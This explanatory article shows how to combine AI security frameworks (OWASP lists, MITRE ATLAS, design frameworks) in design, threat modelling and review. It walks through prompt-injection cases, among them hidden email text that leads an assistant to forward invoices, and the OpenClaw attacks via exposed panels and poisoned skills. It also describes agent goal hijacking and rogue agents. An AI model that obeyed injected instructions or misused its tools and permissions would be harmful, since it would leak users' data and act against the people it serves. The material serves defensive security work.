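# Using AI security frameworks together in design, threat modelling and review

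## The three kinds of framework and the three stages

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with attacks on systems built around machine-learning models. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes it as protecting such systems from malicious actions against their confidentiality (private data stays private), integrity (data and behaviour stay correct) or availability (the system keeps working). Companies, standards bodies and volunteer groups have published many documents on how to do this. People in the field call all of them frameworks, whether they are a list of ten risks or a catalogue of several hundred controls.

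Most AI security frameworks fall into one of three kinds: checklists of common risks, matrices of attackers' methods, and frameworks for designing a system securely. A team that builds or buys an AI system usually wants something from each kind, at different stages of the work.

### Some terms, and one example

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to an input called the prompt. A language model application is the ordinary software around the model, which assembles the prompt, sends it to the model and handles the output. Many applications add retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of documents, such as a company's own files, and adds the relevant passages to the prompt before calling the model. A tool is a function, such as a database query, that the software can run when the model outputs a request for it. An agent is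 a system in which the model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often many in a row without a person stepping in.

The developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved documents all reach a language model as text, and nothing reliably separates them. Prompt injection exploits this with input that makes the model follow instructions its developer did not intend. The injection is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

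Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can send replies. An outsider sends an email containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to a certain address. The employee doesn't notice the instruction, but the assistant processes it with the rest of the inbox and may follow it.

Security people use four words for the parts of this story, and the frameworks do not always keep them apart:

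- A vulnerability is a weakness in the system. The assistant has at least two: the model cannot dependably tell an instruction from quoted text, and the software lets it send mail to any address.
- A threat is a person or event that could do harm, typically by exploiting a vulnerability. Here it is an outsider who wants the invoices and knows how to hide a line of text.
- A risk is the possibility of a particular harm, weighed by how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
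- A control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects the harm. The software could, for instance, hold every message to an outside address until an employee approves it.

The approval step shows why the words need to stay separate. It lowers the risk, because a successful injection now produces a draft that somebody has to approve. The model's weakness is unchanged, and outsiders want the invoices as much as before. Some employees will approve drafts without reading them, so some risk remains. In a well-run organisation, a named person accepts this residual risk.

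The textbook formula is risk = likelihood × impact. In an invented example, if the team expects one theft every four years, costing £200,000, the risk is £50,000 a year, and an approval step that stops nine attempts in ten reduces it to £5,000. In practice, the inputs are mostly guesses. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* criticises guidance that tells readers to estimate the likelihood of an attack when they may know no more about it than the people who wrote the guidance. Many teams therefore rank risks as high, medium or low, which partly hides the guesswork but puts the risks in a rough order.

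### What each kind of framework is for

A checklist is a short list of common risks, or of requirements to verify, that a team checks against its own system entry by entry. The best-known examples come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that published the newest edition of its ten-item list for language model applications in September (OWASP, 2026).

An adversary matrix catalogues the techniques attackers use. It gives each technique its own identifier and groups the techniques by the attacker's goal, such as getting into a system or taking data out. MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, is the main adversary matrix for AI.

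A design framework, such as Google's Secure AI Framework, explains how to structure, build and run a secure system. This kind also includes control catalogues, which are detailed lists of controls that an organisation can assign to people, test and audit.

The mail assistant incident looks different in each kind of framework. In a checklist, the whole incident fits under one heading, prompt injection. An analyst using an adversary matrix would break it into steps (planting the text, getting the model to act on it, moving the invoices out) and look for a place to detect or interrupt each one. A team using a design framework would take a principle, for example that an agent should hold as few permissions as its job requires, and then choose a control that enforces it.

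| Kind | Unit of entry | Main user | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checklist | Risk, or requirement to verify | Developers and reviewers | A list of risks considered and gaps found |
| Adversary matrix | Technique | Security analysts and testers | Attack paths to test, block and detect |
| Design framework or control catalogue | Principle or control | Architects and system owners | Security requirements, with an owner for each control |

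Some documents fit more than one of these rows. One example is a white paper on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and IBM. According to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), the paper sorts nearly forty threats into twelve categories and also sets out mitigations, so it is part threat catalogue and part design guidance. The classification is still useful because the type of entry determines what a team can do with it. A team can assign a control to an engineer, but somebody has to decide how to address a technique before the team can assign it to anyone.

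### Design, threat modelling and review

The design stage starts with a description of the system and produces security requirements. The description covers what the system is for, who uses it, what data it reads, which tools it can call and who runs the model. Newcomers tend to overlook who runs the model. Shostack + Friends Blog distinguishes between organisations that train their own model, those that operate a model somebody else trained, and those that call a model over the internet through a vendor's interface. A company that operates a model for its customers has to supply its own safety tools, while a company that calls a vendor's model has to consider what information each call discloses.

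The choice of framework differs too. For training, the blog recommends a risk analysis by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group, and it describes ATLAS as more for people who operate or call a model. For the mail assistant, whose model the company neither trained nor hosts, the design stage might produce requirements such as "no message leaves the company without an employee's approval" and "the assistant can read only the mailbox of the person using it".

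Threat modelling takes in a diagram and produces a ranked list of threats. The diagram shows the system's components, the data that flows between them, and the trust boundaries, which are the points where data or commands pass between parts of the system that are trusted to different degrees. The assistant has one such boundary where outside mail enters the prompt and another where the model's output reaches the mail server. At each boundary the team asks what an attacker could push across. Practitioners commonly organise the exercise around four questions, which the consultant Adam Shostack popularised:

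1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

The diagram answers the first question. Checklists and adversary matrices help with the second, since few teams can think of every attack unaided. Design frameworks and control catalogues help with the third. The fourth is the easiest to skip. Answering it properly for the assistant would mean sending it a batch of test emails with planted instructions, then counting how many produce an outgoing draft and how many of those drafts an employee approves.

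In the review stage, reviewers use the ranked threats and evidence about the controls (test results, configuration settings, logs and contracts) to decide whether to release the system, release it on conditions or send it back. They record the residual risk and who accepted it. When the organisation is buying the system, the decision is whether to buy, and much of the evidence has to come from the vendor.

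In practice, teams return to earlier stages. A threat found in the second stage becomes a new requirement in the first. If the assistant gains a new tool after release, such as access to the calendar, the team updates the diagram and reviews the list of threats again.

### Many frameworks, few shared definitions

Using the frameworks together is not routine, because there are many of each kind, from bodies that did not consult each other much. In its founding charter, CoSAI (2024) described the guidance as a patchwork, "often inconsistent and siloed".

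Some of the trouble comes from how the frameworks divide up attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that sorts them first by type of AI system and then by the attacker's objective, so an attack that serves several objectives appears several times. Kiribuchi and colleagues note that model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself, has three identifiers in that taxonomy. They sort attacks by technical method instead, and in their mapping, prompt injection corresponds to six entries in NIST's taxonomy and four in ATLAS. Conversely, three attacks that they list separately, all ways of inferring or rebuilding training data, share a single NIST entry. Two teams could therefore examine the same system for the same weaknesses and correctly report different counts.

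The volume of guidance is a separate difficulty. The guide from the OWASP AI Exchange, one of several OWASP projects on AI, is 383 pages long. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. CoSAI has a paper on MCP and OWASP (2026) has a guide to building secure MCP servers, so a developer working on one connector has two respected documents to reconcile before writing any code. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026) reviews the NIST, MITRE and OWASP material and concludes that organisations' most pressing problem is getting from frameworks to implementation. The Shostack + Friends Blog is harsher, arguing that most AI risk guidance is not worth the time it takes to read, often because it doesn't specify which kind of system it covers or doesn't prioritise its advice.

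It is hard to say how much harm conflicting guidance does. SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, says that a practitioner can open ten documents from ten respected bodies and find ten definitions of "AI risk", and that this leads to real incidents. It also gives survey figures on skills, in which 60 percent of organisations say their teams lack the skills to defend against current threats and 27 percent report breaches linked to such gaps. Conflicting guidance may well make a skills shortage worse, but these figures do not measure that effect.

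Several of the bodies that write AI security guidance have tried to remedy this by forming MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). They formed it on 21 April 2026 at an invitation-only forum that the OWASP AI Exchange and SANS convened near Washington. The Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) lists eight charter members: the Center itself, BIML, the Cloud Security Alliance, CoSAI, NIST, SANS, and two OWASP projects, the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project. Of the three publishers named earlier in this section, only OWASP is directly represented. MITRE is not listed, and Google takes part only as a sponsor of CoSAI.

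The members deliberately kept their agreement modest. MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization* records their decisions to coordinate under a common name, to use the code-hosting site GitHub as the shared platform, to leave every participant fully independent, and to prefer light coordination to more committees. The planned first steps included common definitions of safety, security and risk. No member agreed to withdraw or merge a framework. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, Van der Veer (2026), the AI Exchange's founder, told OWASP's board that the effort would at worst produce a map of initiatives in a standard format and some agreed terminology among a few of them, and at best a thriving platform through which many organisations speak with "one voice". He also asked the board to move quickly on the repository, because he did not want other organisations starting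 their own.

MOSAIC has produced little so far. In June 2026 its *Roadmap* still listed the shared definitions as in progress, along with a standard template for describing each initiative and a first joint topic, agent identity, with NIST as convenor. The repository, OWASP's *MOSAIC*, had no releases at the time. The roadmap set 1 August as the target for member institutions to formally adopt a charter, but they do not seem to have announced its adoption. The most usable product is a taxonomy from the AI Exchange, which came with MOSAIC's founding. It is built on an open-source platform called OpenCRE and links terms and controls across the participating standards. SANS Institute described it as a beta in April.

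New efforts have kept appearing. Zenity's *Coalition Chaos* (2026), a post from a company that sells security for agents, counted eighteen AI security initiatives in August, at least six of them launched since April, and found seven working on agents. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that one new initiative, the NVIDIA-launched Open Secure AI Alliance, was proposing its own guidelines within about a week. Zenity saw no shared working group connecting the agent efforts, which is debatable because CoSAI, OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and NIST are all among them and all belong to MOSAIC. Zenity proposed a lightweight body to track who is working on what and flag duplication early, a job it thought nobody was yet doing, although MOSAIC describes itself in similar terms.

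## Checklists: what the OWASP lists contribute and omit

The usefulness of a checklist of common risks depends on how its entries were chosen. For the first two editions of OWASP's Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications, practitioners chose the entries by vote. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the list first appeared three years ago. The 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) put online at the start of August and formally announced in September, is the first to check the vote against a record of incidents.

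### How OWASP ranked the risks

The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that sort the records into categories. Only 6,639 records had enough detail to sort, so the other 1,075, about 14 percent, were left out. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the vote counted for 75 percent of the final ranking and the incidents for 25 percent. The project leads gave the vote more weight so that "one noisy year of data" would not overturn the judgement of people who do the work. The incidents could still move an entry up or down a tier where they differed widely from the votes.

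The table lists the ten entries in OWASP's order, as does SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The last column comes from a diagram in the OWASP document. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes the diagram as a target with three rings. The outer ring contains ways into the system, the middle ring contains amplifiers that make an attack worse, and the centre contains the final harms.

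| 2026 | Entry | What goes wrong | 2025 | Ring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model follow instructions its developer did not intend | 1 | Way in |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Private or proprietary data reaches people who have no right to it | 2 | Harm |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The system can do more than its job requires, and a bad output turns into a damaging action | 6 | Amplifier |
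| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside brings in a flaw or hidden malicious code | 3 | Way in |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the data that shapes the model or its answers | 4 | Way in |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests exhaust capacity or run up costs without limit | 10 | Harm |
| 7 | Misinformation | A person or program acts on a plausible wrong answer | 9 | Harm |
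| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Outsiders extract instructions, tool descriptions or other text that users are not meant to see | 7 | Amplifier |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Retrieval returns documents that the user may not see or that an attacker planted | 8 | Amplifier |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Software passes the model's output unchecked to a browser, database or other program | 5 | Amplifier |

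Some accounts of the list contain errors. ReversingLabs swaps entries six and seven. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells application security testing, says excessive agency rose the most, but it rose three places and unbounded consumption rose four. Because so many entries moved, a record that cites one by number should also give the year of the list.

The two weights don't settle the order by themselves, because the result also depends on how votes and incidents become numbers. The simplest method would average each entry's rank in the vote and its rank in the incident record, with the lowest result coming first. The ranks below are invented, except for prompt injection's first place in the vote, but they fit what OWASP has reported about each entry:

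- Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh on incidents: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5
- Sensitive information disclosure, second on both: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.0
- Misinformation, ninth in the vote and third on incidents: 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 3 = 7.5

Averaging the two rankings puts misinformation about where OWASP put it, but it puts sensitive information disclosure first instead of prompt injection. This happens even when prompt injection is given an incident rank of eleventh, the best possible for a risk outside the top ten. So either the two rankings agree on a place for disclosure that is much lower than second, or OWASP did something other than average the ranks.

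Scores that record how far ahead an entry is would solve the problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that prompt injection scores 10 out of 10 in the vote and 1 on incidents, while disclosure scores 6.5 and 9. Prompt injection then wins by 7.75 to 7.13. With these weights, it stays ahead as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit on incidents. If disclosure had scored 8 in the vote, prompt injection would have come second. Prompt injection therefore needs either a very decisive vote or some judgement beyond the arithmetic to come first. Invicti's account suggests that judgement was involved, since it gives OWASP's explanation for the low incident count as the main reason the entry kept its place. If so, the soundness of the ranking depends partly on whether that explanation is right.

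### Prompt injection and the "defense effect"

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP calls the gap between the vote and the incident record a "defense effect". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP argues that teams work so hard to prevent injection that few clean exploits reach a public database, so the public count understates the risk.

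This may be true, but a low count cannot show it. A company that faces 1,000 injection attempts a year and stops 99 percent of them suffers ten successful attacks, and so does a company that faces 20 and stops half. The first company's count is low because of its defences, while the second's is low because hardly anybody attacks it.

The way incidents get into databases could also lower the count. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products, which researchers and vendors report. When somebody injects instructions into a company's in-house assistant, there may be no product to report, and the company may not notice the attack or may prefer to keep quiet about it. Classification could lower the count too. If hidden text makes the mail assistant forward ten invoices, the incident is a prompt injection, a case of excessive agency and a disclosure of sensitive information. A classifier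 that assigns one label per incident would miss two of these, and if the record mentions only that invoices leaked, the injection will probably be one of them.

Some comments from people close to the list cast doubt on the strength of defences against injection. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo noted that language models have no equivalent of the parameterized query, which separates data from commands in a database, so each mitigation makes a successful injection less likely but does not rule it out.

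Defenses could still explain the low count of recorded injection incidents. Tight permissions and approval steps can prevent harm even when the model follows an injected instruction, and an injection that does no harm seldom becomes a recorded incident. But in that case the low count would be due to those limits rather than to the preventive filters that DCOD credits.

To confirm the explanation, companies would have to log the injections they blocked as well as the ones that got through, along with the defences in place at the time. If OWASP is right, attempts should be common, and weakly defended assistants should suffer more successful injections than well-defended ones that face similar attempts. An easier check would be to relabel the 6,639 incidents with every cause that applies and count the injections currently filed under other headings. Without such data, the case for first place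 rests on the practitioners' judgement. That judgement deserves weight, since many of them attack and defend such systems for a living, but the incident record does not strengthen the case.

### Misinformation

Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, and it finished seventh. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote shows what practitioners worry about, while the record shows what has caused harm.

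The entry covers output that is wrong, incomplete or unsupported but credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that is asked to look for problems and reports a critical vulnerability that doesn't exist, and an engineer loses three hours to it. If the assistant had write access to a live system, it might try to fix the imaginary problem. Among other mitigations, OWASP recommends grounding answers in authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before anything acts on them.

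Security practitioners may have voted the entry low because it hardly looks like a security problem, since a model can be wrong without any attacker. Reporting may also exaggerate the gap, because users see wrong answers, whereas someone who steals data through an assistant tries to avoid being seen. Invicti thinks ranking the entry two places higher is probably still too cautious. Whatever the right rank, a wrong bank account number in an invoice summary can cost the company as much as a theft, and a team of only security staff could easily overlook the entry.

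### Excessive agency in full

Each OWASP entry describes a risk, gives scenarios in which it does damage, and lists mitigations. Excessive agency is a useful example because many people think it is where the damage is now happening. Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement, calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Invicti says the same of sensitive information disclosure in one place and of excessive agency in another.

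The entry defines the vulnerability as one that lets a system perform damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a model. It names three causes, all of which could apply to the mail assistant. The assistant has excessive functionality if the company installed a general mail connector that can delete messages and change forwarding rules, when the assistant only needs to read and draft. It has excessive permissions if it logs in with an account that can open every mailbox in the company. It has excessive autonomy if it sends messages without a person's approval.

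None of the three requires an attacker. An ambiguous request such as "clear out the old invoices" could lead an assistant with delete rights to destroy records the company has to keep. Eric (2026), a Taiwanese security writer, notes in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, based on the text of the entry, that a malicious or compromised tool can also trigger the damage. In that case the attacker gets in through the tool, which is why OWASP's diagram gives this amplifier a dashed outline.

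The mitigations address each cause by giving the model fewer tools and giving each tool fewer functions and permissions. The mail assistant would use a connector that can't delete mail and a login that opens only one mailbox. Sending is harder to restrict because it is part of the assistant's job, so the sending tool has to stay, and messages to outside addresses need approval instead.

This follows the main advice in the 2026 edition, which is to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled, rather than try to build a model that cannot be fooled. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, told ReversingLabs that he finds the advice sound because nobody can guarantee what a model will do with untrusted input, but software can consistently enforce what the model is allowed to do.

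Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the entry's high rank. He argues that a system needs enough agency to repair its own security gaps, and that cutting its agency makes it less capable and less secure. He also expects the industry to respond with ever more approval gates, although nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it is new on every run. He would instead invest in detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes. The argument has some force for an agent that maintains software, but much less for the mail assistant, which has no security gaps to repair and doesn't need delete rights. Fast feedback also comes too late for the first batch of invoices, because nobody can recall an email after it reaches the thief.

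Eric read the mitigations for all ten entries on the list and found that six rely largely on least privilege, authorisation checks outside the model, and checks on output before another program uses it. These six are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling. A team that has sorted out its permissions has therefore made a start on more than half of the list. The other four need different work. Supply chain and poisoning need checks on where models and data came from, unbounded consumption needs spending limits, and misinformation needs ways to verify answers.

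### The agentic list: the model as an actor

OWASP has a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, dated December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners with developing it. According to the leads of the LLM list, their list covers a model that is a component inside an application, and the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools it can call, memory that lasts between sessions and downstream consequences.

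The agentic entries carry the numbers ASI01 to ASI10:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse and exploitation
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure inter-agent communication
8. Cascading failures
9. Human-agent trust exploitation
10. Rogue agents

The first entry, agent goal hijack, covers attacks that change an agent's goal or how it chooses its next steps. The attacker may use a planted instruction, a deceptive tool result, a forged message from another agent or a poisoned document. The entry is close to prompt injection but emphasises what follows, since a hijacked agent can make a new plan and carry it out over many steps instead of giving one bad answer as an injected chatbot does. One of its scenarios is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker's email make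 the assistant leak confidential data without the user clicking anything. The invented invoice theft works in much the same way.

The entry first recommends treating all text the agent reads, including documents and tool results, as untrusted. It also recommends giving the agent's tools minimal privileges and having a person approve actions that have a high impact or change the agent's goal. The agent's instructions should be under change control, its activity should be logged so that an unexpected change of goal shows up, and it should be tested regularly with hijack attempts. For the mail assistant, an alert could go off when a request to summarise the inbox leads to a search for invoices and then a draft to an unknown address. Each step might look harmless alone, and the departure from the employee's request is visible only in the sequence.

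Two neighbouring entries cover cases that can look similar. If the planted text enters the assistant's long-term memory, for example as a note that an outside address belongs to the company's accountant, the case falls under memory and context poisoning, because the damage outlasts the session. If an agent departs from its purpose without an attacker steering it, the case falls under rogue agents.

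In practice the two lists overlap. Excessive agency is about models with tools, yet it is third on the list for components. The 2026 entry on prompt injection also contains agent scenarios. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, reproduces one of them. An attacker places text in a channel that is trusted but open to outsiders, such as a support ticket or an issue tracker. The model reads the text while working with the user's higher privileges, then copies out a database the attacker could not have opened directly. Invicti reports that OWASP regards neither list as complete alone. The mail assistant reads mail as a component and sends it as an actor, so its team needs both lists and will find the same weakness on each.

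### From a risk to a requirement

The OWASP entry "Excessive agency" gives reviewers a topic to discuss, but no way to settle a disagreement about how much agency is excessive for a particular assistant. For a clear answer, they need a requirement that a system either meets or fails.

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) lists security requirements for AI applications. Like OWASP's older verification standard for web applications, it words each requirement as something to verify and assigns it to one of three levels. Level 1 is the baseline for any AI application, and levels 2 and 3 add requirements for systems where more is at stake. One requirement for agents, paraphrased, is to verify that the system blocks privileged or irreversible actions, such as financial transfers and destructive deletions, until a person explicitly approves them.

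A reviewer can test that on the mail assistant in an afternoon. She sends it emails with planted instructions to forward invoices, then checks the mail server for messages that left without approval. Next, she calls the sending function directly, without an approval on record, and checks whether the software blocks the call. The assistant fails if even one unapproved message gets out in either test. The second test is more informative because its result doesn't depend on whether the model follows the instructions in a particular email.

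| | Top 10 entry | AISVS requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example | Excessive agency | Block irreversible actions until a person approves them |
| Question for the team | Could this happen here, and how? | Does the system do this? |
| Evidence | A discussion and a list of gaps | A test result or a configuration setting |
| Possible outcome | A threat to rank | Pass or fail |

The assistant would still meet the requirement if employees approved every draft without reading it, and a company can't use a requirement written for AI systems in general to decide whether its assistant should send mail at all. A verification standard is also much longer than a list of ten, so it is a poor basis for a first conversation with developers. Teams can use the lists to find out which risks apply and the standard to check whether they dealt with them.

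### What the lists leave to the team

Neither Top 10 list defines a pass mark, so a vendor that claims to "comply with the OWASP Top 10" may have tested every scenario in every entry, or may only have discussed the headings for an hour.

An entry's rank reflects practitioners' opinions and incidents from many different systems, not the stakes for a particular one. Misinformation might come first for a tool that summarises patient records, and unbounded consumption for a free public chatbot on a small budget. Eric draws the same conclusion from OWASP's ring diagram, in which attacks move inwards and the defence is planned from the centre outwards. A team therefore has to decide which harm would be worst for its system before it can decide which entry to fix first. For the mail assistant, the worst harm is probably disclosure, because the inbox holds other people's data as well as the company's.

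The lists also come without a diagram of the system, so they don't show where each entry applies. A reviewer checking for prompt injection can think only of the box where the employee types and tick the entry off, forgetting that attachments, calendar invitations and the signatures in forwarded messages also end up in the prompt.

The ring diagram gives some help with the order of an attack. It shows that an injection usually needs an amplifier before it does serious damage, with exceptions such as supply chain attacks that cause harm directly. But three rings are too coarse for an analyst who has to detect the invoice theft while it is happening. The analyst needs to know how the attacker learned that the company uses an assistant, how he tested the hidden text, and what the mail server's logs look like when the invoices go out.

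## Adversary matrices: what MITRE ATLAS contributes and omits

An analyst following the invoice theft needs the attack broken into steps. MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) does this for attacks on AI systems. MITRE launched the site in June 2021 as a companion to ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

### How the matrix is organised

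ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some point in the attack, such as getting into the system (initial access), learning how it is set up (discovery) or taking data out (exfiltration). The website lists the techniques that serve each tactic in a column below it, which is why people call ATLAS a matrix. Some techniques have sub-techniques for their variants. A mitigation is a type of control, with links to the techniques it counters. A case study divides a documented attack into steps and gives the tactic and technique for each.

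The table sets out the record for prompt injection. Most of it comes from PromptRiskDB, an unofficial site that republishes ATLAS data.

| Field | Content for prompt injection | Use to a team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier | AML.T0051 | Refers to the technique in threat models and test reports |
| Description | Malicious prompts that get round the model's defences or issue privileged commands | Helps decide whether the attack is possible on this system |
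| Tactic | Execution | Shows what the attacker gains |
| Sub-techniques | Direct, indirect, triggered | Suggests which inputs to test |
| Maturity | Realized | Shows how strong the evidence is |
| Mitigations | AI telemetry logging, among others | Gives candidates for controls |
| Case studies | An attack on the OpenClaw agent, among others | Shows the steps before and after |

In ordinary computer security, execution means running the attacker's code. Prompt injection belongs under the same tactic because a model can follow an attacker's instructions much as a computer runs an attacker's code. A triggered prompt injection takes effect only after a user's action or an event in the system. For example, a planted email might do nothing until an employee asks the mail assistant about invoices, so a tester who only checks the assistant's behavior when the email arrives would miss the attack.

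Identifiers are safer to cite than names, because MITRE sometimes changes the names. In autumn 2025, for example, "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

A link between a control and a technique in the mitigations field doesn't mean that the control stops the technique. Telemetry logging, for example, records the model's inputs and outputs, which can help a team identify unsafe prompts. On the mail assistant, an analyst might use the logs to find out which invoices were sent out the day before, but the logging wouldn't have stopped them from being sent.

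The maturity field grades the evidence that a technique works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives three grades:

- Feasible: the technique worked in academic or other research.
- Demonstrated: it worked in a demonstration or an authorised test attack on a realistic system.
- Realized: an attacker used it in a real incident.

### Releases and the additions for agents

MITRE now releases new ATLAS data every month (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so published technique counts go out of date quickly. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques as of November 2025. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived copy of MITRE's data file, lists 101 in the 27 May release. In August, *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), from the security training and certification body EC-Council, gave 170. That figure almost certainly includes sub-techniques,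 because otherwise the matrix would have grown by two thirds in three months.

| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Techniques and sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 47 | – | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 112 | 26 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | – | – | – |
| August 2026 | 16 | – | 170 | 35 | 57 |

Much of the recent growth in ATLAS concerns agents. In autumn 2025 MITRE and Zenity added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, mostly for attacks on agents and the data they retrieve. They include poisoning an agent's memory or a single conversation, changing its configuration, finding out which tools it has and what triggers it, and collecting passwords from its settings and the documents it searches. Another covers taking data out through the agent's own tools. This is the last step of the invoice theft, and it had no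 entry of its own before that release.

Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* mentions two later additions. One, which Akamai (a security vendor) dates to 2026, is harvesting credentials through the tools an agent can reach. The other is "clickbait" for agents, meaning web pages or documents built to steer an agent's decisions.

Cunningham and Dotter credit sixteen organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks, with helping to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The work was part of a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024.

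### Following one attack through the matrix

OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. It can read files, run programs and install "skills", which are add-ons that other people have written. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks on OpenClaw, the earliest of which dated from only fifteen days before. Security researchers, rather than criminals, carried out all four.

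In the first, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found that many owners had left OpenClaw's control panel open to the internet. The case record, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, has ten steps. Eight of them, in roughly this order, tell the story:

1. Reconnaissance: O'Reilly searched the internet for control panels and found hundreds.
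2. Initial access: he opened panels that anyone could reach.
3. Credential access: the panel displayed the agent's settings, which held unencrypted keys to other services.
4. Execution: he gave the agent instructions through the panel.
5. Discovery: he asked the agent for its standing instructions and received them.
6. Privilege escalation: by prompting the agent to use its skills, he gained full control of the container, the isolated environment it ran in.
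7. Exfiltration: he could have used the keys to copy private conversations from connected messaging apps.
8. Impact: he could have sent messages in the owner's name.

The last two steps are possibilities that O'Reilly did not act on. The record also contains a second credential access step and a defence evasion step, which means avoiding detection.

A reviewer using the OWASP agentic list might file the whole case under identity and privilege abuse. That label is accurate, but the reviewer needs the sequence of steps to see what to fix first. The first three steps exploit an open panel and badly stored keys, without involving the model. A login page would have ended the attack at step two, while a filter against malicious prompts would have had nothing to examine until step four, after the attacker had taken the keys.

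### Techniques that several attacks share

In one of the other three attacks, researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill and published it on a public registry, where the download count passed 4,000 within an hour. In another, clicking a link to a crafted web page was enough to give an attacker control of the user's computer. In the third, the security company HiddenLayer planted instructions in a web page that led the agent to follow further commands from a remote server.

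MITRE labelled the steps of all four attacks with ATLAS techniques and combined them in one graph, where attacks that use the same technique pass through the same point. The common techniques it names are prompt injection (direct and indirect), agent tool invocation (the attacker gets the agent to run one of its tools) and modifying the agent's configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) uses the term "chokepoints" for the techniques that emerged from this work.

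"Chokepoint" is a little too strong. Strictly, a chokepoint is a step that every path to a given harm must pass through, so blocking it blocks them all. These three techniques are common, but an attacker can sometimes do without them. O'Reilly read the keys off the control panel without using any of the three, and the one-click attack, as MITRE summarises it, involves no prompt injection. Even if OpenClaw had never followed an injected instruction, its users could still have lost their keys to the first attack and control of their computers to the second. Shared techniques are a sensible place to start, provided the team then checks which paths remain open.

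MITRE's table of mitigations also has a gap for one of the three techniques. Against prompt injection, MITRE recommends guardrails, which filter the model's input and output, and limits on the tools an agent can use while it handles untrusted data. But in February, the entry for modifying the agent's configuration was "Still Under Investigation". A team could see from the graph that this technique mattered but had to work out its own defence, such as keeping the settings where neither the agent nor a web page can change them.

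The table is more useful for the mail assistant. It rates exfiltration through an agent's tool as "realized" and lists human approval among the mitigations, which matches the approval step for outgoing mail.

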